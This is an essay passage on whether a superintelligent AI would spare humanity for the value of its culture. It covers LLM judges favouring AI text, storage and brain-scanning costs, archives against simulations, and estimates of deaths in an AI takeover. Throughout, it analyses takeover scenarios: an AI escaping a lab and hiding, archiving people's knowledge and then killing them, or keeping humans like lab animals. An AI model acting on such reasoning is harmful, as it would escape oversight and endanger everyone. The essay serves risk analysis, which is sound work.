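The difference is very large for products and mostly moderate elsewhere. The human side of the comparison is weak because only six people judged each kind of text, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The models also tended to choose by position. GPT-4 picked whichever film summary came first 73% of the time in one set of comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring either author, but the bias still pulls the results towards 50% and can hide part of a preference.

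Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models were responding to AI authorship, since nobody had told them who wrote each text. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that they define the bias as the amount by which models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. They allow that the models may be reacting to a familiar style and rating the product more highly because of it, as people may think a well-dressed stranger more honest.

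In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text, which is different from preferring AI text in general. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of humans. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores mean a model favoured its own summaries, GPT-4 scored 0.71 on one set of articles and 0.91 on the other. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both.

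GPT-4 was also the best of the three at telling which summaries it had written. When the researchers trained the weaker models to recognise their own work, the models that got better at it also preferred their own work more. Swapping the labels on the summaries cut GPT-4's score from 0.73 to 0.32 on the first set of articles, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on the second. Panickssery and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's summaries were better, but they point out that the scores of any two models judging each other add up to more than 1. So for some articles each must have preferred its own summary, and they can't both have been right.

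Later work has found self-preference less consistently. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed Laurito's data, subtracting how much all five models liked each author's texts and how much each judge liked AI texts in general. The remaining preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points. The models in Laurito's study seem to have liked AI prose in general, without each favouring its own. Żatuchin also cites a study of 20 AI judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. He discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

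That preference appears in other tasks. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that models prefer machine summaries to human ones, even when smaller models wrote them, and that the preference is stronger when the two summaries share less wording. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from an online writing forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The study's one AI judge gave the AI stories higher average marks on all 11 qualities measured, and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including originality and value. Its scores barely predicted which human stories people would find surprising.

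The results change when texts are labeled with an author, even if the label is false. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used *Exercises in Style* by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which version better matched each style.

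| Labels on the two versions | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's choices by 13.7. One exercise bans the letter *e*, but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this failed attempt 29% of the time when it was labeled as AI writing and 64% when it was labeled as human writing, while people were less likely to choose it under the human label. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a bias against machine creativity from human writing and from training on human preferences.

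The label led the models into an error. They gave texts credit for a human origin, but the task was to say which text fitted a style, and who wrote a text has no bearing on that. So although the result looks favourable to human works, it isn't the attachment that Grau describes. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that the effect depends on both the document and the judge. Claude marked one text 0.77 points higher when the label credited it to a rival model, whereas Gemini marked another 0.28 points lower.

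These experiments measured how models rank works, but P4, the premise about motive, depends on what a successor would give up to keep them. None of the experiments asked a model to give up anything to keep a human work. A model could pick the AI-written advertisement nine times out of ten and still not be willing to delete the human-written one. The rankings also shift when the labels change, and many come from models that are now two or more years old. They show that training on human writing doesn't guarantee a preference for it, but they are very weak evidence about the settled preferences of a superintelligence.

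### What human successors kept

There is a longer record of what people did with the works of earlier cultures, including ones they looked down on, and most of it concerns neglect. In *Forgotten books* (2022), a paper in *Science*, Mike Kestemont, Folgert Karsdorp and colleagues estimated the losses among medieval tales of knights and heroes. They counted the surviving works and manuscripts in six languages, then applied a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

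The formula relies on the works that survive in the fewest manuscripts, because when many works survive in only one, many others probably did not survive at all. If *f*₁ works survive in exactly one manuscript and *f*₂ in exactly two, at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) works have been lost. With 100 works in a single manuscript and 50 in two, for example, the estimate is 100²/100 = 100 lost works.

Kestemont and colleagues estimated that about 9% of the manuscripts survive, but about 68% of the works. About 81% of the Irish works survive, compared with only about 38% of the English ones. Fires destroyed some manuscripts, and bookbinders cut up others for their parchment.

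Works survived much better than manuscripts because many existed in several copies. If each manuscript had an independent 9% chance of surviving, a tale in one manuscript would have a 9% chance, a tale in ten about 61%, and a tale in thirty about 94%, whether or not anyone admired it. This calculation assumes that the copies face separate dangers. *Hamlet* has millions of copies, but a successor that cleared the Earth for its own purposes would threaten all the copies here at once.

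People have also destroyed works deliberately. In July 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books at a public ceremony in Maní, Yucatán. He wrote that the books contained nothing but "superstition and lies of the devil", and that burning them greatly distressed the Maya. Only four Maya books from before or around the Spanish conquest are known today.

Landa burned the Maya books because he believed they kept people from salvation, not because he thought they were of poor quality. He knew that the Maya wrote about their history and sciences in them. A successor might similarly destroy human works it considered harmful, for instance if it expected them to turn other AIs against it. Landa was also curious enough to write a long account of Maya life, with notes on their script. In the 1950s the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov used those notes as a key to deciphering the script. So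 Landa burned the Maya's own accounts but preserved the evidence about them that interested him.

The Archimedes palimpsest shows the difference between quality and evidence more clearly. In the tenth century a scribe in Constantinople copied several works by Archimedes onto parchment. In 1229 another scribe scraped off the mathematics and reused the parchment for a prayer book. He may not have thought about Archimedes at all. The parchment was worth more to him for something else, and an indifferent successor would pose the same danger to people.

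The Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg recognised the faint text in 1906. It included the only known copy of the *Method*, in which Archimedes finds areas and volumes by imagining thin slices balanced on a lever. Calculus had made such problems easier for over two centuries, but scholars wanted the book because it showed how Archimedes made his discoveries, which he left out of his finished proofs. After an anonymous buyer paid $2 million for the manuscript in 1998, a team spent about ten years recovering more of the text with special lighting and X-rays.

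Modern scholars had far better mathematics than Archimedes, yet they went to great trouble to recover his work, so it can't be a general rule that successors don't value work they judge inferior. But Heiberg was human, as Archimedes was, and had grown up in a culture that revered the Greeks. An AI trained on human writing might inherit some of that reverence, while one that inherited none would resemble the scribe who erased Archimedes' text in 1229 to reuse the parchment.

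### Two attempts to supply the motive

In a 2024 talk, given while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson suggested deliberately giving AIs this motive. He was responding partly to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had raised the idea of running powerful AIs only on noisy analog hardware so that they couldn't easily copy themselves. Aaronson thought developers would find digital AI too profitable to give up. He proposed instead to use instructions and training on human feedback to give AIs what he jokingly calls a new religion.

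Aaronson's first commandment for AIs would be to value any intelligence that nobody can cleanly copy or back up. Under it, AIs should not destroy or enslave such minds, or "upgrade" them to digital form against their will. AIs should let these minds live in peace and reproduce, and defer to their wishes where possible. His reason is that these minds "only get one chance", whereas an AI can start again from a saved copy.

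He extends this to art. He has never wanted to frame a picture made by an AI, because he could get a thousand others just as good by pressing a button. A person who publishes a book has committed part of a limited life to it. If an AI shared this attitude, its low opinion of human books wouldn't matter much, because it would value them as things someone chose to write.

The proposal would protect people better than it protects their works. A text of *Hamlet* is as easy to copy as any AI, so the commandment doesn't cover it. The commandment covers living people only if their minds are impossible to copy, which depends on whether the no-cloning theorem matters for brains. If a scanner could record everything important about a person, that person would lose the protection.

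Aaronson's rule might also cover too much. Ben Standeven, commenting on the talk, objected that bacteria and quantum computers would qualify as well. Aaronson's wording limits the rule to "creativity and intelligence", which probably excludes bacteria, but then developers also have to teach the AI what counts as creative.

Aaronson isn't sure that the idea would help with alignment, and he says human specialness is "no defense against an AI that decides that it doesn't care". The proposal therefore depends on developers being able to give a superintelligence a lasting value that they choose. If they could do that, they could also train it to care about people directly. A rule about copying might still be useful if it were easier to define than caring about people, or harder for an AI to reason its way out of, but Aaronson offers no test of either.

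Van Belle hopes that a superintelligence would find a motive to preserve human culture on its own. His insurance principle answers the objection that it wouldn't value works it judged inferior better than it first appears to, because a being can be superior overall and still lack something an inferior one has, just as a concert pianist may be unable to whistle.

But a mind can understand that something could be lost without minding the loss. People know that extinction is permanent, yet they continue to clear forests. When they do protect against loss, the effort can be modest. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen stores more than a million crop samples in a frozen mountain without anyone having to farm them.

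Van Belle has no empirical evidence for his principles and describes his confidence ratings as subjective and tentative. He has low confidence that a superintelligence would feel a duty to its makers, as a child might to its parents. He gives a "gradualist" principle the same high rating as the insurance principle. Under the gradualist principle, a superintelligence would put its own needs first and allow less sentient species fewer rights and resources. A superintelligence that held both principles could preserve a small sample of humanity and use the rest of the planet for itself.

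His most original suggestion is that a superintelligence might treat us well because it expected to be surpassed in turn and hoped its own successor would follow its example. This motive doesn't depend on the quality of human works, but it does depend on the successor knowing how the earlier AI had behaved and caring about it.

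## Records, simulations and living people: what would be preserved

People could lose their lives even if a successor wants the results of human history and has no substitute for them. The premise that keeping those results requires keeping humanity and its culture going (P5) is false if the successor can store everything it wants.

### How much there is to store

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries little information, about 10 bits a second across a wide range of activities. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Champions who memorise a shuffled pack of cards take in about 18 bits a second.

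At 10 bits a second, 80 years without sleep come to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 3.2 gigabytes. For the 8.3 billion people now alive, the total is about 26 exabytes (26 billion gigabytes), which would fit on fewer than a million large hard drives. Columbia University's *New Coding Strategy Maximizes Data-Storage Capacity of DNA Molecules* describes a method that packs 215 petabytes (215 million gigabytes) into a gram of DNA, so 26 exabytes would need about 120 grams.

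More generous assumptions give larger totals:

| What the archive holds | For one person | For everyone alive | Weight as DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at 10 bits a second | 3.2 gigabytes | 26 exabytes | 120 grams |
| Behaviour at 50 bits a second, the highest rate Zheng and Meister list | 16 gigabytes | 130 exabytes | 600 grams |
| The strength of every synapse | 60 terabytes | 500,000 exabytes | 2.3 tonnes |
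| Non-stop video at a million bits a second | 320 terabytes | 2.6 million exabytes | 12 tonnes |
| A petabyte for each brain | 1,000 terabytes | 8.3 million exabytes | 39 tonnes |

The petabyte figure comes from press accounts of a 2016 Salk Institute study and looks too high. According to the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, the researchers found that synapses, the connections between neurons, come in about 26 sizes, which works out to about 4.7 bits each. R&D World reported that this raised the brain's capacity to at least a petabyte, but a brain would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses to reach that figure. Zheng and Meister use the more usual estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives about 60 terabytes. Even at a petabyte each, everyone's brain data would weigh less than one fully loaded lorry.

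These figures cover only weight and leave out the work of writing the data. Making the DNA to store about two megabytes of test files cost about $7,000. At that price, storing 26 exabytes would cost hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. A successor would need a cheaper way of writing DNA, or it could use the hard drives.

What people have already written takes up far less space. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different books. If the plain text of each is about a megabyte, they come to 130 terabytes, or less than a milligram of DNA. The Internet Archive, which saves web pages, books and recordings, holds more than 100 petabytes, or about half a gram of DNA. *Pushing the Theoretical Limits of DNA Data Storage* (Choi, 2017) cites a forecast that humanity would generate 44 trillion gigabytes of data by 2020. In DNA, that would weigh about 200 kilograms, which is consistent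 with the remark in Columbia Engineering's *This Speck of DNA Contains a Movie, a Computer Virus* that all the world's data would fit in the back of a car.

Language models can shrink text further. The model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and arithmetic coding then stores the actual word in about log₂(1/*q*) bits, where *q* is its estimated probability. A word with a 50% chance takes 1 bit, and a word with a 1 in 1,024 chance takes 10. Better predictions therefore make smaller files, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. No information is lost, because anyone with the same model can reverse the process. *LLMZip* (2023) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters beat the best conventional text compressors in limited tests. At 1 bit per character instead of the usual 8, the 130 terabytes of books would shrink to about 16 terabytes and fit on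 a single hard drive. Including the model, which is needed to decode the text, would add only a few gigabytes.

### Getting the information out of people

Storage is therefore a minor obstacle. Capturing the information is much harder, because so much of human culture exists only in people.

The figure of 10 bits a second hides this difficulty. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. That is reasonable for typing, but a pianist's skill lies partly in how hard each finger strikes. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025), a neuroscientist accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks the rate could be much higher if unconscious ones, such as walking, were counted.

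Ethnologue, a language catalogue, lists about 7,000 living languages and estimates that about 3,000 of them are unwritten. Recordings would preserve how they sound, but a recording that nobody can translate may be of little use. More than a thousand inscriptions survive in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete. Scholars can guess the sounds of many of its signs but can't understand the language. If a language's last speakers are still alive, a linguist can ask them what a word means. The linguist Michael Krauss did this for Eyak, an Alaskan language, and compiled a dictionary and grammar before its last native speaker, Marie Smith Jones, died in 2008. A French teenager later learned Eyak from books and recordings.

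Written records also leave out parts of practical skills. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using only the published descriptions. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, and some of those people didn't know which details of their own design mattered. A superintelligence could probably work out how to build the laser, and how to do other techniques, from physics, but it couldn't learn from physics how a particular midwife calmed her patients.

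So P5 is true for a while, because a successor needs people until it has captured what they know. But that might not take long. A successor able to hold billions of conversations at once could interview everyone on Earth for 1,000 hours in a year, at less than three hours a day. It could also watch people work. After that, it would mainly be missing what people can neither explain nor show, which it might try to get from their brains.

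### Brain mapping in 2026

Nobody can copy a human mind today. The largest complete map of a nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly. It covers the 166,700 neurons in the fly's brain and nerve cord, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. An earlier map of a fly's brain required 21 million images, as The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports. A human brain is about 30 million times larger than a fly's by volume, so the same method would need about 600 trillion images.

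Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Costs are falling, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives a budget of $100 billion for mapping one human brain, or just over $1 per neuron, a price it projects for around 2030. Mapping everyone alive at that price would cost about seven million times the world's annual output.

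Even a perfect wiring map isn't enough to run a brain without the rules by which its neurons compute and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats working out those rules as a separate task from scanning a particular brain to map its connections. Researchers could learn the rules by recording neurons at work, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that nobody has recorded an entire brain at the level of single neurons in any species. They consider the lack of good data a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms.

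Simulations have still made progress. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a replica of a fly's 139,255 brain neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But the replica had no rules for changing its connections, so it couldn't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). This would be a serious defect in a copy of a person. It is also unclear whether anyone could read memories from a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize, still open, for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static brain map.

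Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to record volunteers' brain activity from outside the skull while they watch, listen and remember, and to build a single model from the recordings. The scanners measure the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, so the model would show how human brains generally respond, not what one person remembers. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether such a model is useful or even feasible.

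Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, recalls that in 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a TED audience a hologram of an emulated brain within ten years. Markram lost the leadership of Europe's Human Brain Project in 2015. But Mineault says that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology, and a superintelligence might advance brain mapping much faster than we have.

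A successor might not have to scan people before killing them. MIRI imagines an AI that preserves human brains "in amber", perhaps until aliens want to buy the records. A similar method already exists. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a chemical process that kept the fine structure of a pig's brain intact, though the pig had to die in the process. All living human brains would fit in a cube about 230 metres on each side. If the brains held the information the successor wanted, it could store them until it knew how to read them.

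### What an archive can't do

An archive contains only what existed when the successor made it, while a living culture keeps producing new information. This is the best argument against keeping only an archive, and it would hold even if the successor could record every brain perfectly.

Agriculture has a similar problem. Frozen seeds don't change after they are collected, while crops in fields keep adapting to new diseases and weather. Conservationists therefore try both to store seeds and to keep the crops growing in fields.

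By the earlier rule for option value, something is worth keeping if *pV*, the chance of finding a use for it times the value of that use, is greater than *c*, what the successor gives up. Now let *f* be the share of *V* that an archive keeps, and *k* what the archive takes to keep. The archive is worth *pfV* − *k* to the successor. If living people keep all of the value, they are worth *pV* − *c*. So living preservation is better only if:

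*p*(1 − *f*)*V* > *c* − *k*

Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of a use worth 1,000,000, so that *pV* is 10,000. Sparing humanity takes resources worth 2,000, and an archive takes 20:

| Share of the value the archive keeps | Worth of the archive | Worth of living people | Better for the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,980 | 8,000 | Living people |
| 80% | 7,980 | 8,000 | Living people, just |
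| 90% | 8,980 | 8,000 | The archive |

In every row, people are well worth keeping if the only alternative is to lose everything. But once the archive keeps more than about 80% of the value, the successor does better without the people. Every improvement in recording brings the archive closer to that threshold, so someone who helps record human culture to protect it from an AI might weaken whatever reason the AI has to protect the people.

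The maximum value of *f* depends on whether the successor wants information about the past or the future. About 130 million people are born each year. At this rate, another 100 billion people, about as many as have ever lived, will be born in less than 800 years. If the successor valued every life story equally, an archive made today could hold at most about half of the stories that would exist by then. In practice it would hold far fewer, because most past lives left no record.

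The reply in the 2012 LessWrong exchange is that a single generation might provide enough data. This is plausible for general facts about people, because each generation repeats most of what the last one showed. Suppose that observing the first generation is worth 4,000, each later generation is worth half as much as the one before, and keeping any generation uses resources worth 600. The second generation is worth 2,000, the third 1,000 and the fourth 500. Since the fourth is worth less than the resources needed to keep it, the successor should stop after three.

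New works don't run out in the same way. Someone who had studied everyone alive in 1400 would have learned a lot about human nature but nothing about jazz. A successor that wanted whatever human musicians would think of next would have a continuing reason to keep them. But it would also have to prefer their music to anything it could design itself, and a commenter on *AI Needs Us?* thought that preference unlikely.

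### Simulated people

A simulation could also keep producing new works, which avoids the main weakness of an archive, and it would not require setting aside a planet. Simulating everyone now alive would take a tiny fraction of the capacity of a planet-sized computer, at least if neuron-level detail is enough.

Those who favor preserving living people reply that a simulation might be wrong. Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* agreed that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but expected it to have no use for those people afterwards. Dekan doubted that the calibration could succeed.

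Whether a simulation has to match reality depends on its purpose. If the successor wants to know what actual humans would do in a famine, errors matter. If it wants new novels, it needs only simulated novelists whose work is as good and as varied as that of real ones. Their books would differ from the ones living people would have written. But living people would also have written different books if they had met different friends or caught a different bus, and few would consider those books less human.

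The more accurate the simulation, the harder it is to treat it as only a record. Dekan calls this the "simming problem", a term borrowed from Iain M. Banks, who writes in *The Hydrogen Sonata* that switching off simulated people "amounted to genocide". Bostrom's broader term "mind crime" includes mistreating such people as well as deleting them. A successor that reran all of human history would create about 100 billion people and put hundreds of millions of them through smallpox, and it would do so a thousand times if it ran a thousand versions to see which best fitted the evidence.

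Not everyone accepts that simulated people would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated mind need not have experiences, just as a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Others think consciousness depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If Searle is right, deleting the simulation harms nobody, but a world of simulations would have all the books and conversations of human culture and nobody to enjoy them. If he is wrong, the simulated people matter as much as we do, and copying a culture creates a second population with its own claim to survive.

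In either case, the simulation doesn't save the people it replaces. A woman and her family might be glad that a scan of her woke up in a computer, but if the scanner left her body unharmed, she would still be here and could still die. Scanning by electron microscopy requires slicing the brain, which destroys it. Some philosophers think a good enough copy would be the same person, or would preserve everything that matters about survival. Others think the original would be dead. A successor indifferent to human welfare would have no reason to settle this question before scanning people.

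The successor could also keep simulated people in a state between life and death by pausing them, storing them as files, and running them when it had a question. They would not notice the gaps. They would not have been deleted, but they might live for only a few hours in a million years.

### How living people might be kept

If neither a record nor a simulation would be enough, the successor would have to keep actual people. The kind of life they had would depend on what it wanted from them.

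*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* gives the hopeful answer that a successor would leave us alone so as not to contaminate its data. The essay imagines an AI that escapes from a laboratory, copies itself across the internet, and then keeps quiet while it works on leaving the planet. Humanity might never know it had escaped.

A superintelligence that wanted to learn from living people would have some reason not to interfere with them. Anthropologists know that people behave differently when someone is watching, and biologists who study wild animals try not to feed them. But a superintelligence that left us entirely alone would have to let us build a rival to it, and preventing that would interfere with one of the most important things people do.

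An observer who avoids interfering with the people it studies can't help them either. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to learn what the disease did without treatment. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it because it would have ended the study. A successor that wanted undisturbed data about humanity would have the same reason not to intervene in a pandemic.

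Captive subjects can also provide good data. Laboratories breed mice by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, until the animals are almost genetically identical, and keep them in standard cages. This makes it much easier to tell what caused a result. A successor would do better to study natural human behaviour in free societies, but to test particular causes it might prefer humans bred and housed like laboratory mice.

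The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point about cattle. Even a farmer who is fond of his animals doesn't let them choose their mates, because breeding affects what the herd will be worth. Cattle farming itself may not last, since companies are trying to make beef without cows. Yudkowsky and Soares note that pressure to treat farm animals better comes from people who care about the animals themselves.

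Selective breeding might defeat the purpose if the successor wanted humans exactly as evolution and history had made them. That preference would protect people from redesign, but it might also keep them from changing on their own. A successor that prized humanity as it was in 2026 could prevent any change it considered inauthentic, including medical progress and new languages. It would then lose the evolving culture that was supposed to make living people better than an archive.

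One comment on *AI Needs Us?* suggests that real people could live on thousands of staged planets under an artificial sky. A successor that wanted to know which parts of history were accidental would learn more by comparing a thousand small Earths than by watching one undisturbed Earth, much as Salganik and colleagues used eight separate "worlds" in their music experiment. The inhabitants might live ordinary lives, but some would live through wars that the successor had started as experiments.

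### What it would take to spare the Earth

All these comparisons depend on *c*, the value of what a successor would give up to spare the Earth. This could be extremely small compared with everything a superintelligence might eventually control.

The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. This share is π*r*²/(4π*d*²), where *r* is the Earth's radius (6.4 × 10⁶ metres) and *d* is its distance from the Sun (1.5 × 10¹¹ metres). A successor that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for us and still have nearly all of the light. The gap would have to move with the Earth. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would let through about 4 parts in 100,000, almost 100,000 times as much.

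Yudkowsky doubts that needing only a small share of the Sun's light gives Earth much protection. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, he compares asking a superintelligence for that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18, the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of sunlight. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over just because he is rich. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and he could spend it on far more than two billion things.

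Some people hope that a superintelligence would be easygoing and stop at a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky replies that AI companies train their models to be persistent, because persistent models solve harder problems. If a company built an AI that withdrew to live quietly, the company would consider it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI might also build a more ambitious one to save itself work.

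Yudkowsky agrees that people would survive if the AI wanted them to. He points out that keeping all human bodies running takes only about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing food would take perhaps 100 times as much, because crops waste nearly all the light they receive.) He argues only that the small amount of energy required would not give the AI a motive to keep people alive.

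Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks this misses the real question. In an exchange with Soares, he estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. Even a very weak preference for sparing people could outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on many causes, such as protecting the environment or treating fictional characters well. Christiano thought there were many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, rather than 99%.

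Soares replied that even if an AI cared slightly about something like humans, it might not want actual humans. People who care about wild places sometimes want to change them, for instance by reducing wild animals' suffering. An AI might similarly replace us with an improved imitation, and Soares would not count that as survival.

Ryan Greenblatt made more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If a successor plans to expand across the universe, he thinks sparing people would mainly delay it. For example, it might have to build more slowly to avoid boiling the oceans. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and almost certainly less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a year's delay would lose less than a billionth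 of them.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that a successor would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either for its own reasons or because others would reward it. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that it would keep people alive. After allowing for stronger motivations and for people killed during the takeover, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%.

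Keeping people alive could also take much more than a billionth of the successor's resources at the time it has to decide. An AI that has just taken power controls little beyond one planet. If it is impatient, a month's delay may matter more to it than any number of distant galaxies. If several AIs are racing one another, a few days could determine who wins. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for an AI to kill humanity, and Greenblatt includes it among the cases in which a weak motivation to spare people would fail. In another of these cases, the successor never gets round to acting on that motivation, as people often neglect things they care about only slightly.

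A successor might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun has most of the mass within four light years, which would be useful for making computers. Taking the Sun apart would leave the Earth dark, even if the successor had planned to leave a gap between its collectors to let sunlight through. But it could replace the sunlight using nuclear fusion. Doing so for a billion years would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of hydrogen, less than five trillionths of the Sun's mass.

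The strongest support for the argument from information is how little of the successor's resources sparing the Earth might take. If it takes only a billionth, human culture doesn't have to be worth much to justify it. But Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth, which is a thousandth as much. Suppose that continuing human culture is worth five billionths of its resources to the successor, and that simulations would keep 90% of this value. The living people would then add only half a billionth, less than the billionth needed to spare the planet. If the simulations kept just 50%, the living people would add two and a half billionths, and the planet would be worth sparing.

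Greenblatt notes that even then, a successor with only a very weak motivation to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and move everyone into a shelter. A successor that wanted human culture to keep developing would have to decide how much of the outside world that culture needed.
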